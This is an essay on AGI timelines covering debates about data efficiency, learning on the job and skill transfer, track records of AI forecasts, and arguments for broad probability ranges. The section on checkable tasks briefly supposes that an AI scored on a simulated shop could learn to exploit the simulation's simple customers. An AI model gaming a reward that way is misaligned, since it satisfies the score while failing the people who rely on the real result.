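Counting solved problems doesn't measure the change very well either. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) looked in August at five well-known lists of open problems and found three problems that people had solved with AI that year. These were the Jacobian conjecture and two problems from a list by the mathematician Ben Green. METR called this a crude measure because solved problems vary so much in value. Within three months, AI had also helped settle the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes problem,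 which is about the equations of fluid flow. Each of those probably matters more than all three earlier ones.

### Learning from less data

The third prediction concerns how much training text a model needs. Someone who reads 50 books a year from the age of 10 to 40 reads 1,500 books, or about 150 million words if each has 100,000. A model trained on ten trillion words uses over 60,000 times as much text. Benson-Tilsen later said that his figure of 300 times less data should have been 1,000 or 3,000 times less. He mainly doubts that a model trained on ten times as many books as a well-read person reads, or 1.5 billion words in this example, could match the best models.

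Demski used to think that language models needed so much data because their design couldn't represent human concepts properly. He changed his mind because of the BabyLM Challenge, in which researchers train models on roughly as much language as a person learns from. By adjusting the design and training on the same text more times, they built models that matched GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019. Benson-Tilsen responded that GPT-2 was much worse than current models. Demski replied that the challenge's budgets were small, so a company spending heavily on the same approach might get much further. He also expected larger models to need less data for each thing they learn.

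The experiment shows that a model can gain some fluency in language from about as much data as a person gets. It leaves open the much bigger question of whether that is enough for the reasoning of a modern model, and in 2026 Benson-Tilsen still listed data efficiency among the large gaps between AI and people. Companies have had little reason to close this gap while they could collect more text. That will change as they run out, so the next few years will be a fair test of Demski's view.

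Reinforcement learning partly avoids the problem. A model can produce perhaps millions of practice attempts from one short task description, and it may learn methods that the developer doesn't know. It can therefore learn a lot from very little human writing. But this does little to help when there are only a handful of cases to learn from, as when a doctor faces a new disease or a manager enters a new market.

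### Learning on the job

A language model's settings normally stay fixed once training ends. It can use the text it is given, including its own earlier notes, but it doesn't build up skill through experience as an employee does. Several commenters on the debate considered this the main thing missing. They pointed to a public experiment in which Claude played the video game Pokémon and kept getting stuck. The model had to summarise its history repeatedly to save space, so it couldn't tell that it was going in circles.

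Demski expected longer working memories to fix such loops, and he appears to have been largely right, since GPT-6 Astra can keep track of a single enormous job. But keeping track of a job doesn't mean getting better at it with experience. Wiblin suggests that someone who knows a piece of software well may need only a tenth of the time a newcomer would. An AI that begins every job as a newcomer loses most of that advantage, although it can make up for some of it by reading all the documentation in minutes.

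Benson-Tilsen doubts that learning on the job is the one missing piece. People have said "we just need X" about memory, self-play and many other things, and he thinks they usually picture a far more powerful version of X than the one researchers build. If developers kept training a model every night by today's methods, it would still need many examples to learn each new idea. The past two years partly support him, because models improved enormously without learning on the job. Its absence therefore can't have been what was holding them back on long, well-specified tasks. Learning on the job may matter much more in work where the important facts aren't written down.

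### Work without quick answers

Cole Wyeth, another commenter, thought Benson-Tilsen had chosen the wrong weakness. He said creativity is hard to define, but models in 2025 were obviously bad at getting things done. He judged that a high-school student would have run a small vending-machine business better than Claude did. Demski replied that developers had hardly begun to train models for this kind of work. Benson-Tilsen didn't think this weakness was a fundamental obstacle either, and said he wouldn't be surprised if AI soon managed vending machines.

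Wyeth said he would change his mind if AI completed realistic software tasks that take a person 8 to 16 hours. The best models passed that length in 2026 on METR's self-contained tasks and can now complete ones that take a person a full working week, but these tasks aren't very realistic. The work that OpenAI's own researchers give to agents is closer to what Wyeth had in mind. According to OpenAI, the agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help in October, so the task length at which they succeeded half the time was about three hours at most.

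The agents are improving quickly, though. In March they succeeded on 23% of tasks of two to four hours, and in October on 35% of tasks twice as long. So the length of task they could handle at a given success rate at least doubled in seven months. If it doubles every seven months, going from three hours to Wyeth's 8 to 16 would take 10 to 17 months. This estimate is rough because the mix of tasks may have changed.

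In November, Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard for an employee on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% of that standard and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two are about level on Epoch AI's index of ordinary tests. The models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

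These are exactly the faults Benson-Tilsen would have predicted, though they are also common among junior researchers. One organisation's tasks and graders can't represent all office work, but the 17-point gap between two models with nearly equal test scores shows that ordinary tests miss something that matters a lot in practice.

### Why skill with checkable tasks may not carry over

In July 2025 Litt listed the obstacles that he thought kept AI from doing good mathematical research by itself, including long-term planning, consistency, unclear rewards and a lack of training data (quoted in Willison, 2025). He noted that many of them also kept AI from doing ordinary jobs. AI has since done such research, and one might conclude that the obstacles are being overcome everywhere and that AI will do ordinary jobs next.

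Some of the progress in mathematics may come from having a perfect checker outside the model. In 2025 Demski found that when he asked a model for a new proof, it would produce something plausible with a basic error, usually by assuming what it was supposed to prove. Newer models made the same errors, but they were harder to spot. A program like Lean rejects every such proof, however persuasive, so the model can be wrong thousands of times as long as it is right once. A model planning a product launch has no such checker.

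Benson-Tilsen expects AI development to produce systems that are brilliant at short, checkable tasks and oddly weak at slow ones. He argues that natural selection acted on whole lives, so it could favour a small brain change that improved decisions over 20 years just as easily as one that improved reactions within half a second. AI training, by contrast, mostly rewards single tasks that are short and easy to score. Developers also learn mainly from small experiments, which reveal only the problems that show up quickly.

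Writing code gives much faster and clearer feedback than running a business. An AI that writes code can run a test every minute, or more than 10,000 times a week. A manager who changes a shop's prices and waits a month to see the effect gets 12 results a year, and the weather or a new competitor may have caused any of them. A developer could speed this up by simulating the shop and scoring the AI on the shop's bank balance. But that turns the problem back into a checkable task, and the AI may learn to exploit the simulation's simple customers instead of understanding real ones.

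Demski argues that skills should carry over to other tasks because harder tasks demand more general methods. A model can pass easy mathematics tests by remembering standard tricks, but to prove harder theorems it has to notice when an approach is failing, divide a problem into parts and invent useful abstractions. Those skills would be useful in almost any job. Reinforcement learning on mathematics and code did help models with many other tasks, but less than its developers had hoped.

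Both effects are probably real, so the important question is how large each is. Habits such as planning and double-checking should carry over fairly well. Judgement about what is worth doing is less likely to, because in checkable tasks that decision has already been made. Epoch AI's models failed mostly at this kind of judgement.

### What would show the gap closing

Developers could measure carry-over directly, because they keep copies of their models from before and after reinforcement learning. They could give both copies the same open-ended jobs, such as planning a study or advising a small business, and have experts grade the results without knowing which copy produced them. If training on mathematics and code alone raised those grades about as much as it raised test scores, the case that AGI will arrive soon would be much stronger.

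Repeated tests on the same real work would also help. Naam's estimate of a growing gap between METR's tasks and companies' own tasks was uncertain because it combined different sources. A group of employers could avoid that problem by setting aside several hundred past jobs, with records of how long each took, and trying every new model on them. They could then track the ratio of each model's time horizon on METR's tidy tasks to its horizon on these jobs. If that ratio keeps growing, extending METR's trend will give dates that are too early, and by more each year.

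Learning on the job needs a different test. One copy of a model could work in the same role for three months, and a fresh copy could receive all of the first copy's notes on the last day. If the experienced copy does no better than the fresh one, it has learned nothing beyond what it could write down. A good human employee with three months' experience would easily outperform a new hire who had only their notes.

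Benson-Tilsen has mentioned an especially demanding test of whether a model can come up with new concepts. Researchers could train a model on text with every trace of Georg Cantor's "diagonal argument" removed, then see whether it produces the argument on its own. Cantor published the argument, a proof that some infinite collections are larger than others, in 1891, and it became one of the most useful ideas in mathematics. Removing every trace would be difficult because the idea has spread through so much of modern mathematics. It would be easier to watch what mathematicians do with the Riemann proof. If they find a concept in it that they start using to solve other problems, that will also count against Benson-Tilsen's first prediction.

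## How good have past forecasts of AI been?

People who rely on today's forecasts have to judge them partly by how earlier ones turned out. Every forecast of human-level AI whose date has passed gave too early a date, but most recent forecasts of AI's test scores underestimated how fast the scores would rise.

### Early predictions

In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Marvin Minsky, another founder, said in 1970 that a machine would have the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec expected computers with humanlike abilities by around 2010. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) lists these and several others. Some early predictions came true, but much later than forecast. Simon and Allen Newell said in 1958 that a computer would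 be world chess champion within ten years, and it took 39.

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. The most common prediction put it 15 to 25 years away. Experts' predictions looked no different from other people's, or from predictions that had already failed.

This is a good reason to distrust confident dates, but it can't show that forecasts of AGI are usually too early. AGI hasn't arrived, so any forecast whose date has passed must have been too early. If AGI came in 2030, a forecast of 2060 would be off by more years than Moravec's was, but we can't know yet whether that forecast is wrong.

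Researchers have done better when asked about particular tasks. A 2016 survey asked 352 of them when AI would reach 32 milestones. After ChatGPT appeared, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared their answers with what had happened and judged them "just right" overall.

### Recent forecasts of test scores

Since then, forecasters have more often underestimated how fast AI would progress. In October 2026 Todd reviewed forecasts covering the previous 18 months, including his own from the LEAP panel.

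| What Todd forecast | His forecast | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 6 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in spring 2026, and on track |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 12% by 2027 | 5.7% by the end of 2025 |
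| Annualized revenue of the leading AI companies | $225 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July for OpenAI and Anthropic |

Todd counts the first two as misses and the other three as within his ranges. If those were 80% ranges, a well-calibrated forecaster would miss two or more out of five about a quarter of the time, so these results are weak evidence about how well calibrated Todd is. But he expected faster progress than most of the panel. According to *Introducing LEAP*, only 23% of the experts and 6% of the public predicted that AI would have mastered FrontierMath by the end of 2030.

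Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress of the previous few months would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also read test scores too literally. A rise from 2% to 4% looks small, but it doubles the number of problems a model can solve, and a few more doublings take the score most of the way to 100%.

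The LEAP panel seems to have made the first mistake as late as spring 2026. When its survey opened on 20 April, the best 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. That forecast implies a doubling time of about seven months, the same as METR's trend for 2019 to early 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute noted that METR published a figure of 3.1 hours three days before the survey closed.

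Todd's claim that "almost everyone" underestimated AI is too strong, though. Around the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts for the end of that year with the results:

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; 1 is the human expert baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
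| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

The FrontierMath forecast was almost exactly right. Months later, with more information, Todd forecast a lower score for a date a year further off. Many of the people in this survey worked in AI, and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Those who expected AGI after 2030 forecast slightly better than the rest, by a margin that could easily be chance, so the survey doesn't show that people who expect AGI soon are better forecasters.

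Epoch AI considered the forecasters' large underestimate of revenue the most striking result. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many then assumed that revenue would double or triple each year, which would have reached at most $19 billion even from the correct starting figure, but it actually grew almost fivefold.

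This reversed an earlier pattern. According to an analysis Open Philanthropy published in 2023, Metaculus forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks (standard tests of AI) but overestimated computing power, the number of research papers and, to a lesser extent, economic measures.

### The surprise in mathematics

Forecasters did worst on famous open problems. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, according to Todd, the median date for AI solving something like a Millennium Prize Problem was about 2054. A mathematics institute offered a million dollars for each of these seven problems in 2000. AI seems to have solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. The proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, followed in November, about 28 years before the median date. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027.

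The LEAP experts did better than the 2054 figure suggests. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a median forecast of a 60% chance that AI would substantially help solve one of these problems by 2040. Helping is an easier standard than solving, which may explain some of the difference. The experts also disagreed widely: a quarter of them gave at least 81%, and another quarter gave 30% or less.

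A success in 2026 is consistent with the median expert's 60% chance by 2040, but that forecast implied that success so early was unlikely. If the hazard rate was constant from mid-2025, 60% by 2040 means a little under 6% a year, or about 7% by September 2026. An expert who expected AI to get steadily better at mathematics would have put even less of the probability in the first year. If forecasters are well calibrated, some of the events they give a 7% chance will happen, but not many.

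*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may attract too many people who are optimistic about AI's potential. Such a bias could have made these researchers' answers too early, but if it was present, it wasn't nearly strong enough to do so.

### Superforecasters and experts

The largest direct comparison comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 experts and superforecasters made forecasts in 2022 and tried to persuade one another. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to the AI results that later occurred.

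| Result | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (contest mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

Both groups underestimated how fast AI would progress, the superforecasters by much more. If the four results were independent, multiplying their ratios would mean that someone who began by trusting the groups equally should now favour the experts' view of AI by about 65 to 1. But all four results depended on language models improving quickly, so they are closer to one surprise than to four. Counting them as one gives odds of only about 3 to 1.

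The experts' advantage may also have little to do with knowing more about AI. The experts did worse than the superforecasters on the tournament's questions about climate technology, where progress was slower than either group expected. For example, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Perhaps experts tend to expect fast progress in their own field, which makes their forecasts more accurate when the field is moving fast and less accurate when it isn't. Across all 38 questions settled so far, the two groups were about equally accurate.

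Neither group's typical member beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Combining people's forecasts helped a lot, but there was no evidence that the combined forecasts beat extending the trend.

The tournament also asked how likely the philosopher Nick Bostrom was to affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance and the AI experts 9%, though Hadshar reports that only five AI experts answered. The question is still open. The superforecasters' answers about AGI were hard to reconcile with one another. During the tournament they gave a 21% chance that Bostrom would affirm this by 2050, but in a survey soon afterwards they gave only 13% for AGI by 2070, this time defined as AI that could cheaply replace all human labour or transform the economy just as much.

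Superforecasters have since become less cautious. On the LEAP panel, their AGI dates are close to the experts', and they expect AI to reach an 80% time horizon of eight hours in 2028, two years earlier than the experts expect. It may therefore no longer be true that superforecasters underestimate the pace of AI progress.

### How the AI Futures Project graded itself

*AI 2027* is unusually easy to check because it gives numbers for particular months. Its authors measure progress as a pace, where 1 means that events are moving as fast as in the scenario. For example, in the scenario a leading AI company is worth $500 billion in June 2025, about two months after publication. OpenAI reached that value in October, about six months after publication, so the pace on that measure was roughly a third.

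In February, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put overall AI progress at about 65% of the pace *AI 2027* had predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo raised this estimate to 75% in July, and the project gave a range of 70–90% in August.

The scenario's revenue forecast for the end of 2025 was slightly low, at $18 billion compared with OpenAI's actual $20 billion. Its forecast for September 2026 was far too low, at $38 billion for the largest company compared with about $65 billion for Anthropic. The scenario was broadly right that coding agents would spread quickly and that agents for everyday errands would struggle to find users.

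AI 2027's worst benchmark forecast was for SWE-bench Verified, where it expected the top score to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual top score was 74.5%. It also expected the leading company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the real lead was two months at most. AI was speeding up coding less than forecast too, mainly because the authors had lowered their estimate of how much it was helping programmers in early 2025. By August, they considered their forecast of public concern about AI their biggest error, and China's government had not brought the country's AI companies into one national effort as the scenario described.

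The scenario has AI take over coding at the start of 2027, 21 months after publication, and reach superintelligence by the end of that year, after 33 months. At 65% of the scenario's pace, these milestones would take 32 and 51 months, putting them in December 2027 and mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the project moved the dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030.

But the estimated pace depends heavily on how the authors average their results. In February, averaging over categories gave 58–66%, while the median of the individual predictions was 84%. The authors sensibly preferred the categories because nearly half of the individual predictions were about computing power. Still, using 84% instead of 58% moves the projected arrival of superintelligence from about the end of 2029 to July 2028.

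Other decisions mattered just as much. The time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the authors' model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the line they had published, which contained an error. The overall range rose to 70–90% in August, but by then they had also stopped counting the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the one for SWE-bench, which had been far off.

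None of this suggests bad faith, since the authors disclosed these decisions and in February chose the average that made their scenario look worse. But even honest self-grading is weak evidence, because forecasters decide which of their predictions count, how to weight them and what their vague sentences meant. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside assessment from autumn 2025, found that progress was about one month behind the scenario. Progress at 65% of the scenario's pace over those six months would have been two months behind.

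The State of AI Report, an annual review that also grades its own forecasts, has a longer record. It counts 33 of its 69 forecasts from 2018 to 2025 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. Even this record can't show whether the forecasts were well calibrated, because they didn't include probabilities. Whether getting about half right is impressive depends on how likely the predictions seemed when they were made.

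### Predictions that came too early

In the most famous recent failures, forecasters expected too much. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would be better at reading scans within five years. In 2019 Elon Musk promised more than a million Tesla robotaxis by the following year, but at the end of 2024 driverless cars from all companies made only 0.27% of US ride-hailing trips. In December 2024 Musk thought it increasingly likely that AI would be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025. Amodei said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months.

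AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks the predictions about radiologists, human intelligence and code as misses, along with Sam Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. Of the five settled forecasts, it marks only the one about the Olympiad gold medal as a hit. This isn't a fair sample, because AI Forecast Ledger looks for the loudest predictions. Its verdict on Altman is also debatable, since the AI Futures Project made a similar prediction, that coding AIs would work more like employees in 2025, and later graded it as fairly accurate.

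Todd judges company leaders' forecasts less harshly. He suggests that if they said something would happen in six months, it usually happened in six to 18. This correction is useful for short-term claims, but it gives a very wide range for AGI. Hassabis's two to three years would become two to nine.

The boldest economic predictions have not yet been resolved. Amodei said in May 2025 that unemployment could reach 10–20% within one to five years, and Musk agreed that August with a post predicting that AI and robots would replace all jobs by 2030. The median LEAP expert expected white-collar employment to grow by 2% by 2030, slower than its usual trend. So far there has been no large effect on GDP or employment, as Todd and most other forecasters expected. They deserve only modest credit, because a forecast that a large economy won't change much soon is usually right.

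Driverless cars may show how such a forecast eventually fails. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the forecaster expects them to make 2.2% of US ride-hailing trips in 2027 and 17.3% in 2030, figures that come from doubling 0.27% every year. The experts' median for 2027 is 7.3%. If the doubling continues, driverless cars will go from barely noticeable to common within about four years, after a decade in which people predicted them too early. A serious accident or new regulations could stop the doubling, and the forecaster points out that even one flat year would make a big difference.

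### What a record on benchmarks is worth

Reviews written before a forecast's final date tend to find that forecasters underestimated the pace of AI progress. For example, a prediction that AI will solve a great mathematics problem in 2054 fails as soon as AI solves one, but a prediction that AI will replace all jobs by 2030 can't fail until 2030, however unlikely it looks. Todd's review therefore counts some very late forecasts as failures but can't yet count the most extreme early ones. This probably makes the overall record look more one-sided than it is, though it doesn't explain the errors on FrontierMath, where forecasts for the end of 2026 were too low by a factor of almost three.

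Even a perfect record of forecasting benchmark scores wouldn't show that someone can predict when AGI will arrive. Epoch AI notes that Lifland and Erdil, who have forecast very different dates for AGI, disagree less about how fast scores will rise than about what the scores mean. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on short-term questions had almost no relation to how likely they thought long-term catastrophes were.

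AI can also beat a benchmark long before it takes over the job the benchmark is meant to represent. At the end of 2025, the best models scored above the human expert baseline on RE-Bench, yet AI companies still needed their researchers. RE-Bench's problems are well defined and give quick feedback, while real AI research involves millions of lines of code and many tasks at once, just as a radiologist's job involves more than reading scans.

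How much the record should change someone's AGI date depends on why they chose that date. Suppose two experts both expected AGI in 2050. One thought it required a certain amount more of the progress that benchmarks measure. If that progress turns out to be twice as fast as expected, this expert should halve the remaining 24 years and move the date to 2038. The other thought AGI required judgement that benchmarks don't test, and can reasonably stay much closer to 2050.

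## How confident should a forecast be?

When experts disagree about what AGI requires, anyone who can't tell which of them is right has reason to take all their predicted dates seriously. Toby Ord therefore recommends "broad timelines", forecasts that give a real chance both to AGI within a few years and to AGI decades from now.

### Why Ord favours a wide range

Ord's main evidence is that well-informed people still disagree after years of argument. They come from different fields, and no one person is well placed to judge everything they know. Someone who names a narrow range of years must think that almost everyone whose estimate falls outside it has misread the evidence. But Ord points out that when two equally capable people disagree, the other person sees more clearly about half the time.

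Even close colleagues can disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive. In 2017, eight people at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute drew their forecasts. Five had medians between 2032 and 2035, but the other three had medians of 2024, 2054 and 2079.

Forecasters are also less sure than their reputations suggest. Kokotajlo is famous for expecting AGI early, but the forecast that Ord cites from early 2026 spreads TED-AI over several US presidential terms:

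| When TED-AI arrives | Kokotajlo's probability, early 2026 |
|---|---|
| Before January 2029 | 28% |
| January 2029 to January 2033 | 35% |
| January 2033 to January 2037 | 13% |
| Later | 24% |

Kokotajlo's most likely year was 2028, his median was 2030, and he gave a 10% chance of a date after 2050. For superintelligence, his 80% interval ran from 2027 to 2195. Ord imagines a policymaker hearing this and concluding that Kokotajlo has no idea when it will happen. Ord thinks that conclusion undersells the forecast but is still a better summary than "four years", which most people would take to mean three to five.

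People who argue about dates sometimes hold compatible views. One person warns that AI could transform the world within a few years, and another replies that it will more likely take ten or twenty. On Ord's forecast, both are right. In 2023 Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil each forecast when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians differed widely, but all three forecasts had an early peak and a long tail, and they overlapped a lot.

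Ord doubts that more benchmark results will settle the matter soon. AI keeps going from poor scores to nearly perfect ones, and then people notice another ability that it lacks. There may be one more of these gaps or ten. His own threshold, transformative AI, adds a delay. He compares a new superintelligence to a brilliant graduate who could get any entry-level job but has never run a company through a recession. He guesses that it could take six months to 20 years to reach senior-level competence, depending on the job.

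Opinion has moved since Ord wrote his essay. In November, *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reported experts saying that superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as the following year. But forecasters still disagree widely. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) compares the State of AI Report's prediction of AGI in 2027 with the LEAP experts' median of 2050, and notes that the report does not define AGI. Some of the 23-year gap may therefore come from wording. Even the AI Futures Project's November forecast gives at least a 35% chance that TED-AI arrives after 2027.

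### Should everyone's opinion count?

One objection is that some experts know more than others. Todd found that superforecasters underestimated recent progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. Many people who answer surveys have probably spent a few minutes on the question, while others have worked on it for years.

This is a good reason to give people unequal weight, but not to ignore everyone outside the group with the best recent record, because skill at predicting benchmark scores may not extend to AGI. Even without the hurried survey answers, there is still disagreement among people who have studied the question closely, such as Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil.

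Averaging can also lose good evidence. Suppose two witnesses saw a car from different places, and each has evidence that would make a neutral person 70% sure it was red. Their average is 70%. But if their evidence is independent, together it should make that person about 84% sure, because the odds multiply (7/3 × 7/3 is about 5.4 to 1). Averaging would be even worse if one witness had also read the car's registration papers.

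AI forecasters are rarely independent in this way. Most use the same measurements from METR and Epoch AI, and they read one another's work. When a forecaster has private evidence, as METR's staff did after their weeks at Anthropic, outsiders should give that person's forecast more weight. But if someone has shared their whole argument and other careful people remain unconvinced, the argument is probably less decisive than its author thinks.

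Deference can also make agreement between forecasters look like stronger evidence than it is, if everyone publishes a forecast they have already adjusted towards their colleagues' forecasts. One reader who replied to Ord tries to avoid this by publishing probabilities close to what they would believe without deferring to anyone. They gave a 50% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within five years, and said that allowing for other experts' views made their forecast only a bit wider and later.

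Other people's views are much less settled. Before the 2025 debate with Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Demski said his forecast depended heavily on whom he had spoken to last. His median for superintelligence was decades away after talking with Benson-Tilsen, and less than ten years away after talking with Kokotajlo. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's early 2026 update, another forecaster first placed their views between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, then decided they were close to Lifland's after looking more closely at the numbers. Forecasters deserve credit for admitting such shifts, but if a conversation can move someone's median by decades, their published range should be at least that wide.

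A more practical worry is that people will use the uncertainty as an excuse to do nothing. Ord expects some ministers to choose whichever date suits them. He compares them to a mayor who learns that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year, and carries on as usual because experts also consider it credible that it won't erupt. Waiting for certainty is no better, since the uncertainty will probably last until AGI is nearly here.

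Ord suggested describing a broad forecast to non-specialists by saying that leading forecasters can't rule out transformative AI before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040. This is clear and much more useful than "nobody knows", but LEAP's experts would reject the claim about 2040, since they see only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039.

### Can anyone be 80% sure?

Benson-Tilsen's criticism is narrower than Ord's. In his *FAQ* he objects to confident forecasts of early AGI, such as a chance above 80% within 15 years. He doesn't claim to know that AGI is far away. In the debate he told Demski that he would have disagreed with a 15% chance by 2030 but wouldn't have found it strange. A probability above one half puzzled him because he had seen no strong evidence that researchers already had most of the necessary ideas.

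His standard is easier to judge as a hazard rate, the chance that AGI arrives in a given year if it hasn't already. An 80% chance within 15 years requires an average of about 10% a year. A constant 10%, which Benson-Tilsen calls "extremely aggressive", gives 79%, while a constant 5% gives only 54%. Kokotajlo's forecast from early 2026 was close to 80% within 15 years, with 76% by January 2037 and 90% some time after 2050.

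Demski compared the situation to water rising behind a dam. For a long time the water was less than an inch deep, but now it is several feet deep and rising fast, and the top of the dam doesn't look very high to him. Benson-Tilsen replied that the water had risen because someone had opened another dam upstream, by which he meant the use of human writing as training data, and that this dam was already fully open. He said there might be other dams upstream, but he didn't know how many there were, when they would open or how many it would take to cause a flood.

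This is an equally good argument against extending the recent rise with great confidence and against being confident that the water will stop. Someone who doesn't know how many dams there are can't rule out that the next one will be enough.

Confident forecasts of late AGI can be held to the same standard. In *Munk AI debate confusions and possible cruxes*, a discussion of a public debate about AI risk, one commenter asks how anyone could be certain enough to bet their life that AGI isn't just around the corner. Few people would bet their lives on any forecast of technology, so a fairer test is whether someone can be at least 80% sure that AGI is more than 15 years away. This requires a hazard rate below about 1.5% a year, and if that rate stayed constant, the median arrival date would be around 2073. LEAP's experts are close to that level of confidence, as their answers imply a 76% chance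 that AGI won't arrive by the end of 2041.

Benson-Tilsen's own estimate of less than 4% looks confident too, but it covered only the leading companies' current line of work and a period of about four and a half years. Someone who spread the probability of AGI evenly over a century would give any period of that length about 4.5%, so a low probability for a short period can come from ignorance.

But an even spread gives this decade no extra weight, even though companies are spending far more on AI than in any earlier decade and more people are working on it. If nobody knows how many ideas are missing, researchers are more likely to find the last one in a year when many of them are looking and have plenty of computing power to test what they find. A forecaster can share all of Benson-Tilsen's doubts about current methods and still think the next 15 years are unusually likely to bring AGI.

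Being 80% confident that AGI is near seems unjustified, and being 80% confident that it is far away now looks even harder to defend. Confidence that it is far away requires the chance of AGI arriving each year, if it hasn't already, to be very low during the years of greatest investment, soon after AI solved problems that most researchers expected to last for decades. An 80% forecast that AGI is near would need that chance to stay high even after growth in computing power has probably slowed.

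### When the model itself may be wrong

A forecast from a mathematical model includes only the uncertainty that someone put into it. The AI Futures Model runs many simulations with different growth rates and thresholds, but if all of them leave out the same obstacle, running more won't account for it. Forecasters therefore use their judgement to adjust the results.

Brendan Halstead's adjustment, which cut the model's chance of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, is a clear example. One way to understand it is as a mixture. Suppose Halstead trusts the model with 80% probability, and otherwise falls back on a forecast that gives only 20% by that date. The combined chance is

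0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20% = 60%

His other cut, from nearly 90% to 80% by January 2035, fits the same weights if the fallback forecast gives about 40% by then, which implies a hazard rate of about 6% a year. Halstead didn't say that he worked this way, but the calculation shows how modest the adjustment is. Someone who used the same fallback but had only 50% trust in the model would give 45% by January 2030.

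Halstead also knew of reasons for an earlier date, such as his expectation that companies would spend more on AI than the model assumed. But he thought unnoticed errors should move the median later, and Lifland's experience supports this. An earlier version of the group's model gave December 2028 for a milestone slightly harder than the automated coder. Lifland set his own median at 2030 because he suspected the model had unknown mistakes, and in August 2026 he thought 2030 looked more accurate. He still adds time for unknown mistakes, but less than before because he and his colleagues have tested the new model more thoroughly.

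This kind of error is likely to make dates too early, because models leave out steps that nobody has thought of, and most of those steps take time. Developers also work hardest on the skills they can measure, so the skills missing from a model are probably improving more slowly than the ones in it. But forecasters can also miss shortcuts, and in November the group moved its dates earlier by much more than was likely under its August model. Moving the median later is therefore only a partial fix. Widening the forecast on both sides, but more on the late side, is safer.

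More evidence won't always narrow a forecast. One of the AI Futures Project's forecasters told a reader that another year of data should reduce uncertainty on average, but could easily increase it. If progress turns out slower than expected, the likely dates move into a period when computing power also grows more slowly, so each remaining step takes longer.

### A mixture of three forecasts

Three forecasts, each with a constant hazard rate, illustrate what a broad forecast looks like in numbers. Their medians fall at the end of 2029, 2038 and 2056, which is 3, 12 and 30 years after the end of 2026. These dates roughly match the later end of Hassabis's range, Ord's median and the median implied by LEAP's answers, respectively.

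If a forecast's median is *m* years away, the chance that AGI hasn't arrived after *t* years is 2<sup>−*t*/*m*</sup>. For the three forecasts, that chance after four years is 40%, 79% and 91%. Weighting them equally gives an average of 70%, or a 30% chance of AGI by the end of 2030.

| Forecast | Chance of AGI in 2027 | By the end of 2030 | After 2046 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early (median 3 years away) | 21% | 60% | 1% |
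| Middle (median 12 years away) | 6% | 21% | 31% |
| Late (median 30 years away) | 2% | 9% | 63% |
| Equal mixture | 10% | 30% | 32% |

The mixture's median is in 2036, and its 80% interval runs from about the start of 2028 to 2084. It implies a 61% chance of AGI within 15 years, well below the confidence that Benson-Tilsen objects to.

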